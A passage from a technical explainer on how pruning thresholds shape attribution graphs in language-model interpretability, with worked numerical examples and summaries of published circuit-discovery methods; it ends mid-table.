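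4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they account for 80 per cent of the total.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the remaining nodes, so that their inputs add up to 1 again.
6. Score each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98 per cent of the total score.

The "say Austin" feature from the first section illustrates the first two steps. It had an edge of 2 from a Texas feature and an edge of −0.6 from a second feature. Their absolute values add up to 2.6, so the shares are 0.77 and 0.23. The shares would be the same if the second feature had supported "Austin" instead of opposing it. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero, which would give the Texas feature the whole share, but their published pseudocode uses absolute values.

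Following every path separately would take far too long, so the software does step 3 with matrices. Let A be the table of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds all paths of one step, A² all paths of two steps, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series comes to an end because edges never run backwards, so no path can go round in a loop. The logit's row in B contains the influence of every node on it.

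If the graph has several logits, the software averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose a feature has an influence of 0.1 on a token with a probability of 0.7, and 0.5 on a token with a probability of 0.3. Its overall influence is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22, most of which comes from the less likely token.

### An example with nine nodes

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, E1 and E2. E1 is the only input to one feature, F, and E2 is the only input to each of five features, g1 to g5. The logit gets 0.40 of its input from F and 0.12 from each g.

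E1 reaches the logit only through F, so E1 and F both have an influence of 0.40. E2 reaches it through all five g features, so its influence is 5 × 0.12 = 0.60. The influences of all the nodes add up to 2.0.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| E1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| first g | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| second g | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| third g | 0.12 | 0.88 |
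| fourth g | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| fifth g | 0.12 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the pseudocode keeps the nodes whose running share is at most 0.80. These are E2, E1, F and one g. The five g features are equal, so which one the pseudocode keeps depends only on the order in which the software lists them.

The software then rescales the remaining edges. The logit's remaining inputs, 0.40 and 0.12, add up to 0.52, so F's share rises to 0.40/0.52, or 0.77. The route through the g features supplied 60 per cent of the logit's input in the full graph but appears to supply 23 per cent in the pruned one.

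| Threshold | g features kept | Original input from F | Original input from the g features | F's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| no pruning | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Unlike with the sliders described earlier, a higher threshold keeps more of the graph, because the threshold is the share of influence to retain. At 0.90, F still looks more important than the g features combined. At 0.95, the g route looks larger, as it is in the full graph. A reader would therefore pick E1 as the more important token at the default setting and E2 at 0.95.

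Rescaling makes this error harder to notice but doesn't cause it, since F has more than three times the weight of the surviving g either way. With the original shares, a reader could add 0.40 to 0.12 and see that almost half of the logit's input was missing. After rescaling, the visible inputs add up to 1, so none of the input appears to be missing.

The result can also depend on whether the node that crosses the threshold is kept. The pseudocode drops it, but Mazur and colleagues, who applied the method to an image generator, keep it, because they take the smallest set of nodes that reaches at least 80 per cent. Under their rule two g features would survive at 0.80 and four at 0.90, so the g route would look larger at 0.90. One extra node can matter in a small graph, though it hardly matters in a graph of several hundred.

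The edge step removes nothing in this example. At a threshold of 0.80, four edges remain, with scores of 0.77, 0.77, 0.23 and 0.23, and the software must keep all four to reach 98 per cent. If F also took 1 per cent of its input from E2, that edge would make up about 0.4 per cent of the total score, and the software would remove it.

In real graphs, most edges disappear along with their nodes. Keeping one node in ten leaves only about one pair of nodes in a hundred, so if the edges are spread fairly evenly, the first step alone cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 100. Edges typically fall by a factor of about 500 in total, so the second step contributes a factor of about five.

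### What the 80 per cent measures

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share, and it stops at a node without inputs. The total influence of all nodes is therefore the average number of steps in a walk. In the nine-node example, every walk takes two steps, so the total is 2.0.

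A long path therefore counts several times, once for each node on it. Suppose we replace F with a chain of three features, F1, F2 and F3, each of which passes everything on to the next. The chain still supplies 40 per cent of the logit's input, but the total influence rises from 2.0 to 2.8. E2, E1 and the chain account for 79 per cent of that total, and adding one g feature would bring the share to 83 per cent. At a threshold of 0.80, the software now removes all five g features, although nothing about them has changed.

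E2 stays because its influence of 0.60 is still the highest in the graph, but it has lost all its edges and appears alone on the screen. Van Ham and Perer had the same problem with important nodes that are reached through unimportant ones.

Ameisen and colleagues found such a chain in their graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where a path of length seven consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. They had built that graph with *per-layer transcoders*, whose features each write to a single layer. Features in their preferred *cross-layer transcoders* can also write to all later layers, and in the graph built with these, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer.

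The average path was 3.7 steps long in the graph with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 in the one with cross-layer transcoders. A setting of 80 per cent can therefore cut two graphs of the same prompt in different places just because one has longer paths.

A threshold of 0.80 also doesn't mean that the pruned graph explains 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues write that the default settings reduce the "behavior explained" by only 20 per cent, but they say in their appendix that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence lost. In the nine-node example, the nodes kept at 0.80 have 76 per cent of the influence but supply only 52 per cent of the logit's input. Neither percentage can be used to predict what the model would do if it had only those nodes.

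Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. Ranking by influence has better support, since influence predicted the effects of ablation better than simpler measures did, but this doesn't establish where the cutoff should be.

### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the acronym graph from the first section. Its prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

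| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. When Ameisen and colleagues use the score to judge pruning, they also count pruned nodes as errors, so the score falls as the graph shrinks.

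Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 removes 82 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.13, about four times as much per node. The last cut removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, more than ten times as much per node as the first. For this prompt, a threshold of 0.90 looks like a reasonable compromise for anyone willing to read 137 nodes instead of 55. But this is a single short prompt, and a long one might have a very different curve.

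A second, stricter measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of the logit's input that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error. It is 0.52 in the nine-node example at a threshold of 0.80, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

Two graphs can have almost the same completeness score but very different replacement scores. For a prompt about patent examiners, a graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths are the likely reason, because every step in a path must be free of errors. If 80 per cent of each node's input is free of errors, the probability that a path of 2.3 steps contains none is about 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. With 78 per cent and 3.7 steps, the probability is about 0.40. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match may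 be partly luck, but the calculation shows how longer paths can greatly reduce how far a reader can trace a graph, even when completeness is almost the same.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder so that fewer features are active. Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning by taking transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruning their graphs at different thresholds. Neither approach worked best alone. They estimate that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should show, with pruning removing the rest. Someone who wants about 20 features per token in the final graph would therefore start from a transcoder with 100 to 200 active features per token.

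### Building only the part that matters

The procedure so far builds the full graph and then throws most of it away. This is wasteful, because finding the inputs of each node takes a separate backward pass, a calculation that runs through the model in reverse. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes use an adaptive version:

1. Compute the inputs of the logits.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating the ones whose inputs are still unknown as errors.
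3. Compute the inputs of the most influential of these unexplored nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a set number of explored nodes.

This is similar to how van Ham and Perer grow a subgraph around a focus node. Here the output serves as the focus node, and the software always continues from the best candidate it has found.

Van Ham and Perer subtract a fixed amount from a node's score for each step away from the focus node, whereas influence is multiplied by the share at each step. Three steps with a share of 0.5 reduce it to 0.125 of its starting value, but three steps with a share of 1 leave it unchanged. A feature far from the output can therefore rank as high as one next to it.

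Van Ham and Perer also know the importance of every court case before they start, by counting its citations. A feature's influence, however, depends on paths the software may not have found yet. In the nine-node example, the software first finds F with 0.40 and each g with 0.12. If it explores F and then one g before it reaches its limit, it has found only one of the five paths from E2 and estimates E2's influence at 0.12 instead of 0.60. Exploring more nodes can raise this estimate but never lower it.

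Diffusion solves a similar problem for court cases, but the adaptive method can't use it, because the method can detect that E2 lies behind a g only after exploring that g. The error is largest when a node acts through many weak features, none of which looks worth exploring on its own.

Mazur and colleagues used this kind of construction for their image generator because exploring the full graph was infeasible. They started from a single feature instead of a logit, explored 50 features at a time and stopped after 1,000 backward passes. To choose the limit, they compared 500 passes with 1,500 on 30 target features. The larger limit increased the average size of the pruned graphs from 317 to 652 nodes, but brought their predictions only slightly closer to the results of ablation.

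Mazur and colleagues fold the unexplored features, which have known effects on the graph but unknown causes, into nodes called truncation errors. These nodes stay visible and are separate from the nodes for transcoder errors. If most of the input to a feature comes from truncation errors, the limit was too low, and a longer calculation may help. If most of it comes from transcoder errors, the researchers need a better transcoder instead.

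### Thresholds for separate parts of the graph

A single ranking of all nodes can remove an entire part of the graph if its nodes are weak compared with the rest. The image generator that Mazur and colleagues studied has an image stream and a text stream, which exchange information through attention. The image features are mostly in later layers and the text features in early ones. To avoid losing a whole region of either stream, the researchers rank the two separately and keep 80 per cent of the influence in each. They apply the 98 per cent rule for edges separately too.

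Error nodes are exempt from pruning. Mazur and colleagues argue that removing them would make it impossible to tell an unexplained input from a pruned one.

Keeping the same 80 per cent of the influence left graphs of quite different sizes. Graphs with an image feature as the target had a median of 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges. Those with a text feature as the target had a median of 493 nodes and about 61,000 edges, although they had started with fewer than half as many nodes. The sizes differ because influence is spread more evenly in some graphs than in others. If five nodes have 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the influence, the first two reach 80 per cent. If each has 20 per cent, it takes four. The size of a pruned graph therefore depends partly on how concentrated the influence is, and a larger graph doesn't necessarily mean the model did more work.

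Mazur and colleagues also calculated what happened to each target feature's direct input. Averaged over 86 graphs, 62 per cent came from visible features, 19 per cent from error nodes and about 10 per cent from the model's original inputs. Pruning had removed about 5 per cent, and small cut-offs during construction accounted for the rest. The 5 per cent lost to pruning is much less than the 48 per cent lost in the nine-node example, so the default setting doesn't always distort the inputs that badly.

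But these percentages are signed, so removing one input of +3 and another of −3 would count as no loss. In some of the graphs, the gap between the target's value and the sum of its visible inputs shrank after pruning, because the removed inputs happened to offset an earlier error. Mazur and colleagues note that this is a quirk of the measure and doesn't make the graph a better explanation. The averages also hide a large difference between the streams. Visible features supplied 84 per cent of the input for text targets but only 46 per cent for image targets, where error nodes supplied another 30 per cent.

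In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold to each pair of layers. They study why a language model chose a wrong token over a right one. Each node in their graphs stands for everything the model holds at one token position in one layer, rather than for a single feature. An edge shows how much of the difference between the two tokens' logits passes from one node to another. They also need to prune, because the longest prompt in their speed tests had 1,508 tokens, which makes over 1.1 million possible edges between one layer and the next.

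Their software offers two rules. One keeps every edge whose absolute weight exceeds a fixed value. The other looks at each pair of layers separately and keeps the strongest edges until they make up a set share of the total weight for that pair. Suppose the edges between two late layers have weights of 10, 5, 3 and 2, and those between two early layers have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Rule | Late edges kept | Early edges kept |
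|---|---|---|
| Weight above 4 | 10, 5 | none |
| Weight above 0.9 | 10, 5, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 75 per cent of the weight for each pair | 10, 5 | 1, 0.5 |

Tan and colleagues recommend the fixed value when the weights are similar in all layers. If the weights differ, as in this example, a fixed value high enough to thin out the late layers can remove the early ones completely. The second rule avoids this, but it has the same weakness as other local rules. It keeps the strongest edges between every pair of layers, even pairs that hardly matter for the answer.

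The share for each pair is also a poor measure of how much strength survives along complete paths. If every node loses 10 per cent of its input at each of ten steps, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the total path strength survives end to end. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it scores a node by its complete paths to the output before deciding whether to keep it.

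After removing edges, Tan and colleagues keep only the nodes that can still reach the final position in the last layer, where the model chooses its token. Every visible node is therefore on some path to the answer. This step would also remove E2 from the nine-node example with the long chain, where E2 ended up without any edges. The published pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues has no step for removing such a node. The graph would look cleaner without E2, but the reader would lose the only remaining sign that something other than E1 and its chain had mattered. Before hiding a node that can no longer reach the output, a tool could check the node's influence in the full graph and, if it is high, restore the node's strongest path to the output.

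### The settings in public tools

Most people who work with attribution graphs use existing software. The documentation of one open-source library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists these settings and defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `max_n_logits` | 10 | the number of possible next tokens |
| `desired_logit_prob` | 0.95 | the total probability those tokens should cover |
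| `max_feature_nodes` | 7,500 | the number of features |
| `node_threshold` | 0.8 | the nodes kept, by influence |
| `edge_threshold` | 0.98 | the edges kept |

The last two are the values that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, so anyone who runs the library with its default settings gets the same cut-offs. According to the documentation, the node rule keeps nodes with a cumulative influence of at least the threshold. This suggests that the library, unlike the original pseudocode, keeps the node that crosses the threshold. Two programs both set to 0.8 may therefore return slightly different graphs.

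The first three settings limit what the software computes, and the last two limit what it keeps afterwards, so raising the node threshold can't bring back a feature that wasn't among the first 7,500. The library can also save the raw graph in a separate file, which is worth doing for anyone who may want to compare several thresholds later, because computing the graph takes most of the computation.

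Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lets people generate attribution graphs without any hardware of their own. Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their overview. Later additions, described on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, include a layout for long prompts and the ability to *steer* a node, which means changing the strength of a feature and seeing how the model's output changes. Steering lets the reader of a pruned graph test a visible node on the model itself, but it can't help with a node the reader doesn't know about.

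Users can also upload graphs they made elsewhere. According to another post in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site has a validator that reports errors and missing fields in an uploaded file. The menus of public graphs include Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and graphs of Gemma-2-2B from the open-source library.

The threshold can also determine which features automated tools examine. The method in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gets a graph through Neuronpedia and selects nodes by cumulative influence. It then measures how their features respond to a set of related prompts and uses the responses to infer what each feature does. A feature below the cut-off never gets a description, so someone who searches the descriptions for a concept may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use that concept.

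Anthropic's public viewer, a simplified version of the one its researchers use internally, shows details when users hover over or click on a node. This helps them read the nodes left after pruning. To judge what is missing, they also need to know how much the software removed and where.

A reader can answer only the first of these questions from a completeness score. A score of 0.70 could mean that every node has lost a little of its input, or that most are intact and one important node has lost nearly all of its input. The truncation error nodes of Mazur and colleagues are more informative because each has edges to the nodes it affects, but they cover only features that the software never explored, not those it explored and then pruned.

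Juniper, the tree-based tool for ordinary graphs, shows how many of each node's edges are hidden. That count would be less useful in an attribution graph, where a node may have lost thousands of edges that hardly matter. A better label would give the share of the node's original input that is still visible. In the nine-node example at the default threshold, the logit's label would read 52 per cent. The software can calculate this share from numbers it already has, as long as it does so before rescaling the edges.

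## Which mechanisms can pruning hide?

The visible share of a node's input shows how much is missing, but not what. A mechanism missing from a pruned attribution graph looks the same whether pruning removed it or the full graph never contained it. If pruning removed its nodes because they scored too low, a higher threshold brings them back, but no threshold can show a mechanism that was absent from the full graph.

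### One concept, many features

Pruning ranks nodes one at a time, so it can remove many weak features, as it did with the g features in the nine-node example, and keep one strong feature that contributes less than they do together. This can easily happen in real graphs, because transcoders often divide one concept among several features. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital", which respond to it in different cases and contexts. They also grouped together six features for saying a "D".

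Suppose a concept supplies 12 per cent of the logit's input. If the transcoder has one feature for it, that feature has an influence of 0.12. If six features split that input equally, each has an influence of 0.02. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep the single feature but remove all six, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

Larger transcoders may make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder leaves smaller errors, but it may split a concept among features that are each too weak to survive pruning.

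Merging the six features before pruning would solve the problem. But the researchers found no automated method that could produce all the groups they needed, and grouping by hand is practical only once the graph is small enough to read.

### A feature without a cause

Pruning can also keep a feature but remove most or all of the inputs that activate it. Suppose that feature T supplies 30 per cent of the logit's input. T gets 20 per cent of its own input from feature M and 10 per cent from each of eight others. M then has an influence of 0.06 on the logit through T, and the others have 0.03 each. With a cut-off of 0.05, M is the only visible input, and after rescaling it appears to supply all of T's input instead of a fifth. A cut-off of 0.07 removes M too, so T has no visible input.

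A reader can at least notice the second case. Tokens and error nodes can start a path, but an active feature normally needs input from earlier nodes, so a feature without incoming edges is a sign of pruning. A break in the middle of a chain is harder to spot. If M gets its input from an early feature that has other routes to the logit, pruning may keep that feature and remove M. The reader then sees the early feature and T with nothing between them, and may think they belong to separate mechanisms.

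Ameisen and colleagues use "chain-breaking" for a different problem, in which the transcoder has no feature for one step of a chain. A higher threshold can restore M, but not a feature that the transcoder never learned. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk by merging chains of similar features, but the merging can hide part of a mechanism. The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, unlike the cross-layer graph, shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers.

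### When either of two components is enough

Earlier methods worked on graphs of larger components, mainly MLPs and *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each attention step. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), published in 2023, tests the edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each with the signal from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with a different name. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next. This requires running the model a great many times.

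*Edge attribution patching*, also from 2023, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward runs and one backward run:

|change in L| ≈ |(e_altered − e_original) × ∂L/∂e|

L measures the model's output, e is the signal on the edge, and the gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes when e changes slightly. The software keeps the edges with the highest scores.

Both methods start from the intact model, which causes trouble when one component can take over from another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which two components can combine. In the following example, components X and Y each have a value of 1 when they are on and 0 when they are off:

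| Relation | Output | Both on | One off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | min(1, X + Y) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | max(0, X + Y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | (X + Y)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the OR case, switching off either X or Y alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still on. A method that tests each component in the intact model therefore discards both, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Edge attribution patching also discards both. X + Y is 2, well above the point where the output stops rising, so both gradients are zero.

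When either of two components, X and Y, can produce a behaviour alone, ACDC keeps only one of them. If it removes X first, removing Y would then reduce the output to 0, so it keeps Y. If it tests Y first, it keeps X. Either circuit works on its own, but a reader who switches off Y in the full model to stop the behaviour will find that it continues.

The reverse test starts with X and Y off and restores one at a time. It finds both components, because restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. But it misses AND pairs, because restoring only one component has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run both tests. They classify an edge as AND if only the removal test finds it, OR if only the restoration test finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two tests have to keep about the same number of edges, or the software will misclassify some ADDER edges.

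They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. One was to complete sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to" with the right name. The others were to choose a later year and a matching pronoun. They cut each circuit, of 100 to 5,000 edges, out of the model and measured how well the rest could still do the task. If a circuit includes the backups, the rest of the model should do badly.

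Removing the circuits found by the combined tests did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by removal tests alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, which fits the prediction that this method misses both edges of an OR pair. The circuits found by the combined tests also varied less between runs. In the ACDC circuits for the name task, OR edges almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

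However, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output. A circuit needs only one edge of an OR pair to work, so testing how well it works on its own can't reveal that the other edge is missing.

### Backups in attribution graphs

Influence in an attribution graph doesn't depend on what would happen if a feature were turned off. If two active features each add 1 to a target, each gets half of the credit, even if one would have been enough. Neither score drops to zero, but pruning can still remove them because each scores only half of what a single feature would.

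A backup feature that activates only when something else fails is inactive on the prompt, so it is missing from the graph even before pruning. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report signs of such backups among the attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To change one of the model's predictions, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that a later head takes over when an earlier one stops attending to the right word.

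Even without silent backups, more than one set of components may produce the same behavior. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used two attribution methods to select neuron rows, the sets of weights that each produce one output of a layer. Setting either method's rows to zero made language models refuse hateful and criminal requests, although the two methods selected largely different rows. The study concerns weights rather than attribution graphs, but it is a good reason not to assume that a working circuit is the model's only mechanism.

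### Heads that cooperate

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) studied the name task in GPT-2 small. In the Dylan and Ryan sentence, *name mover* heads copy a name to the output, and *S-inhibition* heads stop the name movers from copying Dylan, the subject. The S-inhibition heads matter through their effect on other heads, and edge attribution patching gives them low scores. Using this method to remove about 94 per cent of the edges also removed some of the S-inhibition heads.

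The researchers' alternative first uses edge attribution patching to remove only the edges with very low scores. A slower method called *edge pruning* then selects which of the remaining edges to keep by learning a setting for all of them together. This approach preserved four S-inhibition heads.

| Method | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 4 seconds |
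| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 2,921 seconds |
| Two stages | 0.759 | 1,579 seconds |

The two-stage method took 46 per cent less time than edge pruning alone but was slightly less accurate, as measured by agreement with a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. It makes sense to use a quick-to-compute score for a lenient first cut and a more careful method for the second. But the result comes from one task on one small model, the researchers hadn't optimised the first threshold, and the evidence about the S-inhibition heads comes from comparing drawings of the circuits.

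The result also seems to conflict with the prediction by Chen, Yang and colleagues that removal tests find components that depend on each other. This may be because the S-inhibition heads partly substitute for one another. Each would then look unimportant when removed alone, as in an OR pair, even though the name movers depend on at least some of them.

### Features that have no effect on their own

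Similar problems occur with transcoder features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared ways of choosing features from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One method, modelled on ACDC, replaced each feature's activation in turn with its value on an altered prompt. On average, this had a measurable effect for only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama, so the method couldn't rank the rest.

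Another method estimated each feature's effect from gradients. The researchers then ran the transcoder version of each model with only the chosen features and compared its predictions with those of the original. The table gives the *KL divergence* on the name task, which is 0 if the two sets of predictions are identical and increases as they move apart:

| Model and method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
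|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one at a time | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, gradients | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama, one at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama, gradients | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Testing features one at a time worked slightly better for the first 50. After that it hardly improved, while the gradient method kept finding useful features. The gradient method did better here than in the OR example, presumably because few real features are in a range where the gradient is exactly zero.

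The gradient-based rankings that the researchers compared gave nearly the same results with 400 features or more. Sets of this size already contain most of the important features, so it hardly matters which one is added next. The researchers consider sets of this size too large for people to understand, so the choice of ranking matters most for the small graphs that people can read.

They also tried to rescue features just below the cut-off that work well with features above it. For a feature b below the cut-off and a feature c above it, they compute

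Syn(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M measures how much of the model's behaviour the features restore. For the three relations in the earlier table, this gives 1 for AND, 0 for ADDER and −1 for OR. The method raises a feature's score if the result is positive and ignores it if it is negative. It can therefore rescue a feature that cooperates with others, but does nothing for a backup.

In Llama, the adjustment kept a feature for words that begin with "J" that would otherwise have been pruned. This feature helped another one detect given names such as "Jacob" (a synergy of 0.156) and overlapped with a feature specific to "Jacob" (−0.375). For sets of 50 features, the adjustment reduced the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 for Gemma. These gains are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.4 to 0.6, and there were none at 200 features.

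### Why attention went to one place

Attribution graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, whatever the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

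The researchers found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. But the graph has no edge for a feature's effect on where a head attends. A feature with only that effect would have zero influence on the output in the graph, so pruning would remove it early. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent could bring back the node but not the missing connection. The word "National" in the acronym prompt may be a milder case. It had very little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected attention.

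Kamath and colleagues later added the missing connections. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of positions, one that is looking for information (the *query*) and one that may supply it (the *key*). Because this score is a product of the model's states at the two positions, it can be written as a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j) + other terms

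Here a(i) is the activation of a feature at the query position, a(j) is the activation of a feature at the key position, and w(i, j) is how strongly the head connects them. The other terms come from constants and reconstruction errors. Suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has activation 2, a "correct answer" feature has activation 3, and their connection has strength 0.5. This pair adds 3 to the score.

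With this method, the researchers found that the heads responsible for the answer "B" attended to "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

They also explained why Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model copied the earlier "Sally". The new analysis showed that the heads attended to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could attend to, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

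These explanations also need pruning. If each position has 100 active features, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. The software sorts the pairs by size, so an effect spread over many weak pairs can again go unnoticed. Positions also compete for attention, and the researchers still have to look by hand for reasons why a head did not attend to the alternatives. They replaced the transcoders with a different kind of feature to find out which heads carry each edge. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

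Other researchers have tried to make attention itself easier to explain:

- Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the simple signals that some parts of a model write and attention heads read.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from recognisable features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.
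- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes a model use far fewer attention connections. To account for 90 per cent of the effect between two features, the trained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary GPT-2.

The extra training shrinks the graph without a stricter threshold, but the graph then describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

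### Features that the model suppressed

A feature can matter because it is off. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. The model therefore answers when asked about Michael Jordan, but it doesn't recognise the invented name Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stay on. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were off.

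Suppose a question adds 3 to a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name subtracts 5. The total is −2, so the feature stays off. The graph shows neither the feature nor the suppression, even though the feature would have been active without the name.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates among tens of millions, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, some with known and some with unknown names, and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest switching off active features to see which inactive ones turn on. Both methods compare the model's original run with a different one, which a graph of the original run can't show.

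### When the path ends in an error

A circuit graph can show error nodes but not the computation behind them. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for a macro that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The text was very different from the transcoder's training data, which may explain the errors.

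Raising the threshold can't help here because error nodes have no inputs to restore, but a better transcoder might help. This limitation is awkward for anyone studying attempts to trick a model, since such prompts are often deliberately unusual.

### The case for pruning

An unpruned graph with millions of edges also hides mechanisms, because nobody can read it. The best argument for pruning is that a small part of the graph often accounts for much of the model's behaviour. Chen, He and Mesgarani found that 100 features chosen by their gradient method reproduced the model's predictions about as well as 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, and those 100 features recovered only about 35 to 40 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

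Pruning may also leave features that are easier to describe. The researchers had one language model write a description of each feature and another write texts from that description, then checked whether the texts activated the feature. On a task of completing documentation for Python code, the average clarity score for Llama was 0.77 for sets of 50 features and 0.64 for sets of 100. A looser threshold may therefore add many nodes that a reader can't make sense of.

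The simplified diagrams in papers leave out more than the pruning threshold removes. Ameisen and colleagues often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains. This is sensible for a diagram that introduces one interesting mechanism. But a reader who wants to know whether the model also used another mechanism should start from the interactive graph, and raise its threshold before concluding that the mechanism is absent.

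## How can a pruned graph suggest a mechanism that the model does not use?

The nodes and edges that survive pruning can mislead a reader too. In the Dallas graph, the path from "Dallas" through the Texas features to "Austin" could give a false impression in three ways:

- An edge could be false. The Texas features might have no effect on the "say Austin" features in the model itself.
- The edges could be real but have false prominence, because they hardly affect the answer.
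- The path could be real and important but only part of the mechanism. A reader who overlooked the shortcuts from Dallas to Austin would make this mistake.

### Paths that cancel out

Influence ignores signs, so a source can get a high score even if its effects cancel out. Suppose source S is the only input to features F and G. F raises the logit by 1 and G lowers it by 1. Without the signs, each supplies half of the logit's input, so S has an influence of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum. But removing S would switch off both features and leave the logit unchanged.

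Now add a second source, T, whose only route to the logit is a feature H that raises it by 0.5:

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total | Change in the logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
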